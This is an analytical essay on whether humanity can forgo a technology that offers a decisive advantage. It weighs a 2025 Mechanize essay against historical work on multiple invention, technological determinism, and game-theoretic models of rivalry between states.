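# Can humanity forgo a technology that gives its owner a decisive advantage?

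## What does it mean to say that a technology cannot be forgone?

To forgo a technology is to never build it despite being able to. Societies often ban, license or postpone technologies, but historians and philosophers of technology have long disputed whether societies can forgo one. The dispute is sharpest over technologies that would give their owner a decisive advantage, a gain so large and quick that those without the technology cannot hold their position against those who have it. Some writers hold that somebody will always develop such a technology, regardless of policy. Others hold that the course of technology depends on choices, and that people who call it inevitable help to make it so.

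*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the clearest recent statement of the first view. The three published the essay on 6 October 2025 on the website of their company, Mechanize. Its immediate subject is AI agents that take over entire jobs, a kind of automation that Mechanize is working toward. An advertisement below the essay seeks software engineers who want to "accelerate the inevitable". This commercial stake in the conclusion is a reason to check the steps of the argument carefully, though it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

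### The argument, step by step

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in the way and slow the water down, but it reaches the valley floor in the end. Without the metaphor, the argument has four steps:

1. Inventions follow a fixed order of dependence. Nobody can build a telescope before somebody has learned to grind lenses, and once the prerequisites are there the invention soon follows.
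2. Controls on a technology succeed only where people have a substitute, that is, another means of getting most of what the technology offers at a similar cost.
3. Nuclear weapons are therefore the true test of whether humanity can control technology, because no conventional weapon comes near their power. Many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to limit their spread.
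4. So somebody will develop any technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. Governments may manage to delay it or to regulate its use, but they cannot forgo it.

The evidence offered for the first step is multiple invention, in which people who knew nothing of each other made the same thing at nearly the same time, and the similarity of civilisations that developed apart. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, Spanish and Aztec societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. Even if all of this is right, an order of dependence is only a list of what must come before what. Lens grinding has to precede the telescope, but that does not mean lens grinders must go on to make one. Something else must drive people from one invention to the next, and in this argument it is the advantage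 the technology offers.

The argument therefore depends mainly on the second step, which is stronger than the evidence for it. Barnett and colleagues point out that the United States could nearly end nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams could replace it. This supports the claim that a technology is easy to control when it has a substitute, but the argument also needs the claim that control fails without one. For that, they offer three cases besides nuclear weapons. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but did not stop Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, and the effort collapsed within five years. In all three cases the technology already existed, so they show how hard it is to contain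 a technology that somebody has. The conclusion is about a different situation, in which everyone able to develop a technology tries to leave it undeveloped.

Human cloning looks like an exception, as the essay acknowledges. It replies that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. This is a fair reply, but it narrows the thesis. Early on, the essay claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever anyone now chooses. By the end, it claims this only for technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. The narrower claim is much easier to defend, and it is the one worth testing.

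The reply also makes the claim hard to refute. Nobody can observe that a technology will never come, so a defender can redescribe any case of forgoing as a delay that has not ended yet. The word "quick" keeps the narrower claim from being empty. If a technology would benefit its owner within a few years and everyone able to build it leaves it alone for a generation, that ought to count against the claim.

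### What the claim runs together

Delay means developing a technology later than would otherwise have happened. Restraint in use means possessing a technology but limiting or refusing its use. Barnett and colleagues allow that both may be possible, so a moratorium that eventually lapses does not contradict them, nor does a weapon that its owner never fires. A government that wants ten more years to prepare for a technology is asking for a delay, which they do not rule out.

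How much they have conceded depends on how long a delay can last. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the essay, keller accepts a good deal of determinism and takes up the metaphor of the stream, pointing out that plenty of the world's water sits in lakes and glaciers far from the ocean, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The human example is the Amish, who still exist despite every incentive of the modern economy. That example shows less than keller would like, because the Amish live inside a state that has the technologies they refuse, and nobody is trying to conquer them. But the general point still holds, because a delay of two centuries is the same as a permanent refusal for everyone now alive.

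A second distinction is between national forgoing, where one actor leaves a technology undeveloped, and universal forgoing, where everyone does. Barnett and colleagues say that universal forgoing is beyond humanity's capabilities. They say only that national forgoing would be ruinous, because a nation that chose not to adopt AI would quickly fall far behind the rest of the world. A country could still make that ruinous choice, so a state that gives up a technology while its neighbours develop it does not refute the claim about humanity.

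Universal forgoing is far harder, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose ten states could build a technology, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of abstaining for good. Universal forgoing fails if only nine of them abstain, and the chance that all ten do is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Real decisions are not independent. A treaty that all ten trust would raise that chance, while a rumour that one state has started building would lower it, since its rivals would then have a reason to follow.

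The claim also conflates whether a technology comes, when it comes and what form it takes. Barnett and colleagues assert all three at once ("roughly the same way"), but their own examples give mixed support for the third. Writing appeared repeatedly, but on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. Whether such differences are trivial depends on the case, and keller thinks they can be most of what matters. In keller's account, Britain was always going to lose its large colonies, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who knew only that independence was coming would have known very little about what to hope for or work on.

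### Older reasons for the same conclusion

The view in the essay is a form of technological determinism. Some determinists hold that technology develops by a logic of its own, others that it shapes society, and many hold both. The first idea is at issue here. Its defenders have given quite different reasons for it, and most attached conditions that the recent version leaves out.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul found the reason in the whole system of "technique", by which he meant methods and organisation as well as machines. *Ellul and Technique*, a summary of his thought, lists autonomy and universality among its characteristics and describes its progress as self-augmenting and without limits. Its parts are so closely connected that changing one affects all the others, which leaves little room for refusing a single invention. Yet in *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) also argued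 that the ancient Greeks deliberately rejected technique as an exercise in self-mastery, and permitted only modest techniques that met material needs. Whether or not he read the Greeks correctly, his account makes autonomy a feature of modern society rather than a law for every society.

The American economist Robert Heilbroner came closer to the "tech tree" of the Mechanize essay. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), he argued that the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because technology advances along one main path. As evidence, he cited simultaneous inventions, the absence of sudden leaps (nobody experimented with electricity in 1500) and scientists' ability to predict capabilities decades ahead in general terms. He explained these patterns by arguing that a society can't apply knowledge it lacks or build what its workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria had a toy steam engine, but Watt's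 engine required an industry that could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

Heilbroner called his evidence grounds for plausibility, not proof. He also limited the sequence to societies that are interested in originating and applying such technology, which concedes that a society might not be. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but took root in neither country for lack of government interest or a market. They succeeded in America largely because the government backed them and labour was expensive. Whether people adopted the invention thus depended on policy and wages. Heilbroner ended by calling determinism the problem of a particular epoch, one that has released the forces of technical change while its means of guiding them are still rudimentary. On that account, a society's inability to refuse a technology comes from its institutions, which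 can change.

Military competition, on which the recent argument relies heavily, is also central to *Can we survive technology?*, an essay that the mathematician John von Neumann published in *Fortune* in June 1955, when he sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. Von Neumann (1955) feared that the earth had become too small for the coming weapons and industries, but he dismissed suppressing the most dangerous technologies as a "pseudosolution". He thought the sciences were so intertwined that, in the long run, suppression would require ending all technological progress. Useful and harmful techniques were, in his view, so closely related that even military secrecy could separate them for only perhaps five years. Because harmful techniques have military uses, whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage over those who keep it, so a ban would have to be enforced worldwide. Von Neumann observed that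 an authority capable of this could exist only if states had already resolved the international problems that made people want the ban.

This argument improves on the one from substitutes because it explains why bans fail: good and bad uses are closely linked, and cheating is rewarded. It also applies to more technologies, since one with a good substitute may be just as entangled with useful science. But it depends on politics as much as on technology. Von Neumann's own premises imply that a world with an effective common authority could ban a technology. He thought the most important obstacle to prohibition was that it went against the whole ethos of the industrial age, but he could also imagine that ethos giving way if the disasters people feared had already happened. He wanted states to stop using war as an instrument of policy, and failing that he recommended patience and good judgement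 from day to day rather than haste.

The most exact formulation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide.

Every qualification in this conjecture matters, and paraphrases tend to lose some. The EA Forum's topic entry *Technological completion conjecture* drops "effectively", leaving efforts that "do not cease", and extends the result to all capabilities that physics allows. With "effectively" included, research can count as having stopped even if a few enthusiasts continue without results, and the conjecture then doesn't apply. Bostrom was also writing about capabilities rather than particular technologies, so the conjecture can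 still hold if people refuse one technology forever but reach the same capability another way. He added that obtaining a capability does not imply using it.

The condition concerns research in general, so the conjecture still applies if one line of work is banned while science continues elsewhere. Bostrom thought neglected capabilities would arrive by indirect routes, or when general progress had made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort was enough. He named two ways the conjecture could be false: a capability might be too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop the only technology that gives it, although they could. The second is universal forgoing, so Bostrom left open a possibility that Barnett and colleagues rule out for the technologies that matter most.

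The conjecture also has no time limit. If the chance of somebody developing a certain technology were a steady 1 per cent each year, the chance of it being developed would be about 63 per cent over one century and above 99 per cent over five. Given enough time, almost anything with a small but persistent chance of happening will happen. This makes the conjecture plausible for the very long run, but of little help to a government thinking about the next thirty years.

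### The case for contingency

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject the idea that technologies are inevitable. Their central term is contingency, the degree to which an outcome would have differed had earlier choices or accidents differed. *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998), a short and combative statement of their position, argues that close study of how technologies emerge reveals no forces or laws, only engineers, planners and interest groups making choices and fighting over them. It describes a field of "contingency, negotiation, and conflict" where nothing is historically necessary. Its example is the household refrigerator, which runs on an electric motor instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers bought decades ago. Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, is similarly categorical about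 war, where determinism might seem most plausible, and concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic.

The historians' case only partly answers the Mechanize essay. The refrigerator example shows that a technology could have taken a different form, but households would have had cold food either way, so a determinist can accept the whole story. The claim about decisive advantages also doesn't require strict necessity. If such a technology had a 98 per cent chance of arriving whatever governments did, a planner would have nearly as much reason to treat it as fixed as if it were certain. To challenge this narrower claim, the historians need an example of a capability that people could have had, would have gained from quickly, and did without.

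Their other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that people stop resisting a trend when everyone believes it is inescapable, and then it probably is. Dotson (2015), part of a line of research on how citizens come to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, applies that research to Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation". If this argument is right, a long record of technologies that nobody stopped could reflect either overwhelming incentives or a habit of not trying. Only cases where people did try to stop a technology are much use for distinguishing between these explanations.

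Moynihan (2026), in *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, argues that events matter only where not every possible outcome will come about regardless. Some systems keep revisiting all their possible states, so nothing done in them leaves a lasting mark. Others contain states that cannot be left once entered, and his example is extinction. Technological completion sounds like the first kind, since every important capability arrives sooner or later. But even if the determinists are right about that, the order of arrival can decide whether anyone is around for the later capabilities. Bostrom also thought the results might depend on order, institutions and chance.

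### What would have to be true

The narrower claim holds for a technology only if the technology is feasible and the people who could build it foresee its advantage. An advantage they discover only after building it cannot have motivated them to build it. Having the technology must also be better than forgoing it, even after rivals respond and the drawbacks of owning it are counted. There must be no substitute that provides most of the same gain. Finally, at least one of those able to develop the technology must be unwilling to abstain, and the others must be unable to stop them. This last condition is political, and facts about the order of inventions cannot establish it.

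A single counterexample would refute the claim that such a technology cannot be forgone. In that case, everyone able to build the technology would have deliberately left it undeveloped for a long time, even though it was feasible, had no good substitute and offered a large, quick and widely recognised advantage. One state's decision to abstain can't refute the claim, but it is evidence about whether advantage leads to development. If a state had the means to build the technology, faced a rival that had it and still abstained, the advantage did not compel that state to build it. Enough such cases would make universal forgoing seem less far-fetched. The advantage in each case has to be judged by what people knew at the time. If an advantage counts as "overwhelming" only when somebody ended up building the technology, the claim is true by definition and no case, including nuclear weapons, can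 test it.

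## Would the same inventions have come whoever made them?

Barnett and colleagues hold that an invention soon follows once its prerequisites exist, and their main evidence is multiple invention. The telephone is the usual example. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for one at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876, Bell a few hours before Gray. Gray had conceived his device about two months earlier, according to Hounshell's *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1981). If Bell had given up that January, people would very probably still have had telephones before long.

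How much this proves about inventions in general depends on how common such cases are. Estimates range from 0.02 per cent to "almost all", mostly because researchers counted different things.

### Counting multiple inventions

The oldest method is to collect examples of inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, and they thought it could be much longer. The list has 148 cases, by the count in Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. Robert Merton, another sociologist, found 261 in 1961. He also observed that the idea of multiple discovery was itself an example, since writers had been pointing it out independently since the early nineteenth century.

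Such lists prove that multiple invention happens, but they can't show how often, because nobody counted the inventions that had only one inventor. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley nevertheless concludes from surveys of hundreds of significant technologies that almost every one was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often began with an accident or an experimental mistake.

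In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about technological progress, started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions instead of a list of known multiple inventions. He took the roughly 190 inventions that date from 1800 to 1970 and looked for a second inventor of each. He counted anyone who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, made a serious attempt to build one, or succeeded or come close. By this broad standard, 105 of the inventions, or 55 per cent, had a second inventor. In 72 cases, or 38 per cent, at least two people or teams succeeded or nearly did. Neither figure varied much between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions. The overall rate was also fairly steady over the period, although cases where two or more succeeded or came close may have become rarer in the twentieth century.

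The lower figure is more useful here. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, so the transistor counts as a multiple by the broad standard. But the materials of the day almost certainly ruled out a working one, and his patent doesn't show that somebody else was about to deliver a transistor when Bell Labs did. Even the lower figure depends on judgement. Thomas Hancock vulcanised rubber after Charles Goodyear, but apparently only after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's, and Potter tried to exclude such copying. He generally accepted historians' claims that two efforts were independent.

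The record also understates how many people would have made an invention themselves, because they have little reason to carry on once it is public. Even so, Potter's figures are hard to reconcile with Lemley's "almost all". In more than 60 per cent of the cases, Potter found no second person who had succeeded or come close.

Potter gives two reasons why the rate is so high. One is that many people sometimes see the same uses for a new possibility at once, as they did when electricity made it possible to send signals and make light. The other is that many people sometimes work on the same well-known problem with the same materials. Rusting steel was a large and obvious problem, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831.

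### Ordinary discoveries and important ones

Famous inventions are a small and unusual sample. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed studies that tried to cover whole populations of ideas, and these found much lower rates of independent discovery. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists confidentially deposit their models of proteins in a common database before they publish, so researchers can see when two teams were unknowingly working on the same protein. Between 1999 and 2017, that happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins.

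For patents the rate is lower still. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had filed first, so the patent office had to decide between rival claims. It made 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014. Since a decision usually took a few years, Clancy compares them with the about 6.3 million successful applications submitted between 1996 and 2012. Even if every dispute was a true case of independent invention, the rate is about 0.02 per cent of those applications. (Potter wrongly quotes this as a yearly rate.) Clancy also estimated from rejected applications that no more than about 8 per cent of patented inventions are reinvented during a later decade. He puts little weight on this number, because some of the rejected applicants had copied and many possible reinventors had looked up the patent and stopped.

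Whether an invention was inevitable depends on whether somebody else would eventually have made it. Suppose the chance that another person publishes a given idea is 3 per cent each year. The chance that nobody publishes it in twenty years is then 0.97 to the twentieth power, or 54 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is 67 per cent. On these figures, most ideas would still be unpublished twenty years after their discoverer dropped them.

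But the yearly chance is much higher for important ideas. Researchers who estimated in advance how many citations each protein's structure would bring found far more teams working on the promising ones. The busiest group of proteins attracted almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the probability that nobody makes the discovery within twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the main body of human knowledge would be much the same whoever made the discoveries, but that the finer details could have been different.

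The First World War and the Cold War also separated scientists for long enough to provide a rough test. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited recent work from the other side far less, and the titles of their papers grew less alike every year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely touched. One Harvard mathematician had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might know, before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. So isolated groups do drift apart, but the end of the isolation seems to have had only a modest effect on the overall quality of American mathematics, perhaps because both sides already had the most important ideas.

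This is fairly good evidence for the narrow claim that nobody can forgo a technology with a decisive advantage. That claim concerns technologies whose benefits people can see in advance, and many people work on those. Clancy thinks the discoveries that depend most on who makes them are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Some of them may have gone undiscovered for a very long time, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to forgo a technology, since people can't agree to give up something nobody has thought of.

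### Where chance comes in

All these estimates take for granted the knowledge that inventors had to work with, an assumption the economic historian Joel Mokyr objects to. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, Mokyr (2001) argues that multiple inventions show only that an invention was very probable given what people already knew. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan could both make light bulbs because both knew about electricity, so the light bulb would have come without Edison. But Mokyr doubts that any other society would eventually have made one if the West had never discovered electricity.

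In his account, things could have gone differently at three points. People might never have acquired the relevant knowledge of nature. They might have had the knowledge but never turned it into a technique, meaning a set of instructions for making or doing something. Or they might have had the technique and chosen a different one.

Mokyr's main evidence for the first is China, whereas Barnett and colleagues stress how much the Aztecs had in common with the Spaniards. Chinese scholars knew a great deal about magnetism, including the difference between magnetic and true north, but seem to have missed electricity. They also knew of lenses that enlarge and reduce, but did not invent spectacles. Lack of interest can't explain this, because Chinese craftsmen were building microscopes soon after Jesuits brought European optics in the seventeenth century. Mokyr thinks the Chinese had lacked the Greek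 geometry that European lens makers could use.

Anaesthesia shows that people can have the knowledge needed for an invention long before anyone develops it. Chemists first made ether in 1540. Humphry Davy suggested in 1799 that laughing gas might be useful in surgery, and a journal mentioned ether's effects in 1818, but no surgeon operated with ether until 1842. Demand was great throughout, since patients were awake while surgeons cut off their limbs. Using ether did not depend on better science, because even in the 1840s nobody knew how it worked. Mokyr thinks anaesthesia could have come a century earlier, which makes it one of the best cases against the idea that inventions appear as soon as they can. After a well-publicised demonstration in 1846, however, it transformed surgery within a few years.

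A society could refuse a technique when it chooses between techniques. Some of the choices Mokyr describes were close to accidents. By the end of the First World War engineers had three workable ways of transmitting continuous radio waves, and he sees no obvious technical reason why the vacuum tube had to win. Other choices were political, such as the ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan. The radio example is weak evidence against determinism, because the world would have had radio in any case. Similarly, Mokyr thinks Western countries would have been about as wealthy and politically dominant if they had chosen airships over aeroplanes.

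How inevitable a development looks also depends on the point in time from which one looks. If it takes ten steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of completing all ten is 60 per cent. Mokyr believes that Western industrial technology was improbable as seen from 1400 but not as seen from 1800. A government deciding whether to forgo a technology is in the later position, because most of the steps have already been taken and scientists in many countries have read the same papers. Mokyr concedes that if history ran again with the same knowledge, its techniques would differ in detail but not in essence.

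Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reaches a compatible view from research on innovation. He thinks early accidents strongly influence the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually in some form. That leaves plenty of room to delay and steer a technology, but less for everyone to forgo it.

### Inventions that came late

If inventions soon follow their prerequisites, there should be few that people could have made much earlier. The flying shuttle looks like one. A shuttle carries the thread across the loom, and weavers used to pass it from hand to hand. EBSCO's biography of John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle, explains that broadcloth needed two workers to throw the shuttle to each other. In 1733 Kay patented a shuttle on wheels. The entry *Flying Shuttle* describes it as a piece of wood with metal tips that a single weaver could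 send along a track by pulling a cord. Its parts were so simple that carpenters could probably have built one centuries earlier.

Jason Crawford once asked the same question about the bicycle, and he no longer finds the answer mysterious. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, on Roots of Progress, he says that we should count the delay only from when an invention is both technically possible and worth paying for. A demonstration is not enough, because early threshing machines broke down too often and early light bulbs burned out too fast to be practical. The bicycle had to wait for better materials and more precise manufacturing. Even flag signals between ships had to wait until ships carried telescopes, because navies could not otherwise read them at a distance.

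Even after an invention becomes possible, somebody has to have the idea, find the time and money, and fail for a while. Crawford expects this to take years for a recent invention, decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything earlier. The wait shortens as research effort grows, researchers communicate faster and the market gets larger. Disapproval lengthens it. Crawford notes that people in the 1600s still frowned on labour-saving devices, which may partly explain why the shuttle took so long.

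His account is sensible, but it has so many factors that it could explain almost any delay, and "soon" means little if it can cover several centuries. The shorter modern delays are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to forgo a technology today.

In 2026, Potter wrote about the timing of inventions. An extract in (Roughly) Daily gives the example of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. To look for a general pattern, Potter had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, estimate how much sooner inventions could have been made. The estimated delay shrank after 1900, as Crawford's account would predict.

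These figures are a model's subjective estimates. One model can apply the same standard to many inventions, which would take a historian years. But its training data includes how each invention was eventually made, and hindsight makes the ingredients look ready long before they did to people at the time. If the histories in that data describe the obstacles to twentieth-century inventions in more detail than earlier ones, the later gaps will look shorter even if the true waits did not change. Asking the same model again would only test its consistency. To check the estimates, historians would have to date a sample of the inventions without seeing the model's answers. Until they do, the shrinking gap is a plausible hypothesis with weak support.

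Craftsmen in ancient Mesoamerica made small clay animals that rolled on wheels, so they understood the principle, but archaeologists have found no evidence of carts there before the Spanish conquest. The usual explanation is that the region had no horses or oxen to pull them, and that much of the land was too steep or too wet. One objection is that people could have pushed barrows or pulled handcarts instead of carrying heavy loads on their backs. This objection gets some support from Mokyr, who lists the wheelbarrow among the devices that earlier societies could have made but that nobody thought of until the Middle Ages.

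If the usual explanation is right, the cart was missing a prerequisite, and the case doesn't count against determinism. If the objection is right, a useful technology was feasible for centuries and nobody adopted it. Either way, there is no sign that people considered the cart and rejected it. The same is true of ether and probably of the flying shuttle. A feasible and valuable technology can stay unmade for a very long time when nobody thinks of it, but when a government wants to forgo a technology, both it and its rivals have already thought of it.

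### What a joint refusal would have to change

A simple model shows what we can learn about refusal from the frequency of multiples. Suppose each of 1,000 people independently has a 0.2 per cent chance of making a certain invention within some period, such as a generation. On average, two of them will make it. The number who do very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* inventors is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the average.

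With λ = 2, the chance that nobody makes the invention is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, so the chance that somebody does is 86 per cent. The chance of exactly one inventor is 27 per cent, which leaves 59 per cent for two or more. Multiples therefore make up 59/86, or 69 per cent, of the inventions of this kind that appear. If half as many people work on it, λ falls to 1, the chance that the invention appears falls to 63 per cent, and the share of multiples among those that appear falls to 42 per cent.

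| Average number of independent inventors | Chance that the invention appears | Share of multiples among those that appear |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% |

Multiples can thus be common even when there was a real chance of no invention at all. Potter's rate of 38 per cent for successes and near-successes corresponds to an average of about 0.9 inventors per possible invention, and at that average 41 per cent of possible inventions would never be made. This is not a reliable estimate, because the 190 inventions surely differed in how many people could have made them, and those with many potential inventors were more likely to get made and reach the list. Some second inventors also stopped when they heard about the first. But the calculation shows that frequent multiples among recorded inventions are compatible with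 many other inventions never having been made.

In the table, halving the effort lowers the chance only from 86 to 63 per cent. People would have to cut the effort by 95 per cent to lower the chance to about 10 per cent, and even if they kept it that low, the chance would rise to 39 per cent over five such periods. A ban that most researchers obey is therefore more likely to delay a technology than to prevent it.

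The model also assumes that the 1,000 people are independent, which is as unrealistic as it was for the ten states in the earlier example. A joint refusal aims to lower everyone's chances at once, and fear of a rival can raise them together, as it did in the atomic programmes of the 1940s. The average therefore depends partly on policy, and the averages behind the historical record come from a world that mostly rewarded inventors with patents, profits and fame. For example, nobody had asked Bell or Gray to stop when they were racing for the same patent.

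Multiple invention shows that no single inventor is needed. The world would have had telephones without Bell, and a state that gives up a promising technology alone should expect somebody else to develop it. This does not mean a joint refusal must fail, because Gray's work is evidence only of what would have happened if Bell alone had stopped, not if both men and everyone who might have replaced them had agreed to stop. Whether such an agreement could hold depends on what each party would gain by breaking it and what it fears the others will do.

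## Why is it hard to abstain when rivals do not?

A state that gives up a useful technology loses its benefits. If a rival builds the technology anyway, the state may also lose markets, territory or independence. This threat is a large part of the case for technological determinism, because it can push a government into developing something it would rather nobody had.

### Competition as a filter

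In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that economic and military competition confine the development of technology and society to certain paths. His theory, which he called military–economic adaptationism, is a form of technological determinism that does not require technology to have a logic of its own. Critics had mostly used the term "technological determinism" to dismiss claims, and Dafoe wanted to identify when such claims hold.

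Competition between societies resembles natural selection. Societies use different technologies and organise themselves around them differently, and some of these arrangements produce more wealth or military power than others. A society with a weaker arrangement can copy a stronger one or risk conquest, dependence or slow decline. Either way, the weaker arrangement becomes rarer, even if nobody planned or likes this.

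Dafoe treated this as a special case of a wider theory, in which many kinds of pressure can decide which arrangements last. Another kind is the influence of the electric power industry, which helped put electric refrigerators in homes instead of gas ones. Historians who stress contingency are right about outcomes decided by such influence, while determinists have the better case when armies and markets decide. The two schools need not contradict each other, as long as each specifies where its account applies.

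The plausibility of determinism depends most prominently on the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one parliament over ten years will find arguments, accidents and changes of mind, while someone who compares continents over two centuries will mostly see the arrangements that survived. The claim that humanity cannot forgo a technology covers the whole world and the entire future, the scale at which determinism is most plausible.

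This competitive pressure explains the spread of a technology better than its first appearance, because states without the technology are at a disadvantage only once a rival has it. To explain why a state builds it first, we also have to assume that states act on the fear that a rival will get there before them. That fear depends on what states believe about each other, and agreements and inspections can sometimes change it.

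### Two centuries of rivalry

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested whether rivalry between states speeds up the adoption of technology. They observe that new technologies hurt established industries, which lobby governments to block them. A government that feels safe can give in to this lobbying, but one that expects challenges from abroad is more willing to back the new technology because it has more to lose by falling behind. Milner and Solstad argue that such challenges are more likely when many states have similar power than when a few states hold most of it.

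They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and year, they calculated how fast the number of units per person grew. They stopped counting a technology once it was outdated, so that a country that sent fewer telegrams after it got telephones would not look backward. To measure power, they took each state's average share of the world's population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. If sᵢ is the share of state *i* and *n* is the number of states, the concentration of power is

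√[(Σsᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

This equals 0 when all states have equal shares and 1 when one state has everything.

In the main test, which had 82,567 observations, adoption was faster when concentration was lower. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the growth rate rose from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year, enough for use of a technology to double in 12 to 13 years instead of 16 to 17. The link was about 20 per cent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign threat. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

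The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of observations. All countries share the same value for concentration in a given year, so the data contain only 188 values of it. When Milner and Solstad averaged adoption across the world for each year, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation. But the estimated effect shrank by more than a third once they controlled for the worldwide spread of democracy, and other, unmeasured global trends could explain some of the rest.

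The study is about adoption, which matters even more for the question of forgoing a technology. Milner and Solstad also checked whether the twenty technologies were more likely to appear when power was less concentrated, and found no such link. Their results therefore support the view that rivalry makes states adopt existing technologies faster, but not that it makes inventions appear.

Their historical example, the Swedish railways, shows how long a government can resist a technology when it feels safe. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts to build them had failed. Large landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out between Russia and other great powers. Parliament soon agreed to invest large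 public sums in railways, which a leading supporter compared to fortifications. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on building railways.

Swedish politicians had known for years that railways could carry troops, so the change came from a new sense of danger. The distribution of power may not have been responsible. The concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by Milner and Solstad's average estimate would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The outbreak of a war between great powers probably did more to change minds.

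### A game with two rivals

A simple game shows when fear of a rival is enough to make a state develop a technology. Suppose two states each choose whether to develop it or abstain, without knowing the other's choice. The scores here are illustrative. If both abstain, each scores 0.

| | Rival abstains | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | 0 | −l |
| **State develops** | a | −c |

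The sole gain, *a*, is what the state gains if only it has the technology. It is negative if having the technology does more harm than good. The exposure, *l*, is what the state loses if only its rival has the technology, and the shared loss, *c*, is what it loses if both have it. The suspicion, *p*, is the probability the state assigns to its rival developing the technology.

On average, developing scores (1−p)a − pc and abstaining scores −pl. Developing is therefore better when

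(1−p)a + p(l−c) > 0

Abstaining is hard because being the sole owner is attractive, and because the technology protects its owner against a rival that also has it.

Suppose a state gains *a* if it alone develops the technology, loses *l* if only its rival does, loses *c* if both do, and gets 0 if neither does. If *a* is positive and *l* is greater than *c*, the state does better by developing the technology, whatever it believes about its rival. With *a* = 5, *l* = 10 and *c* = 4, developing leaves it 5 better off if its rival abstains and 6 better off if its rival develops. Both states therefore develop the technology, and each ends up with −4 when it could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does not solve it, because a state certain that its rival would abstain would still do better by developing.

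The result changes if being the sole owner is a burden, for example because the technology is expensive and dangerous to keep. With a = −2, l = 10 and c = 4, the condition becomes −2(1−p) + 6p > 0, so developing is better only if suspicion exceeds 25 per cent. Neither state wants the technology for its own sake, and both can go without it if they trust each other. But a rumour that raises suspicion from 20 to 30 per cent is enough to make one state start building. Its rival then has a good reason to build too, which appears to confirm the rumour.

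If *c* is greater than *l* and *a* is positive, each state wants to be the only builder. This could happen if a war between two owners would be worse than living under a rival's dominance. With a = 5, l = 4 and c = 10, building is better only while suspicion is below about 45 per cent. Suspicion therefore discourages building, but joint restraint is still unstable, because a state that trusts its rival to abstain will build to gain the advantage for itself. Each state also has a reason to announce early and loudly that nothing will stop its programme, in the hope that the other will give up.

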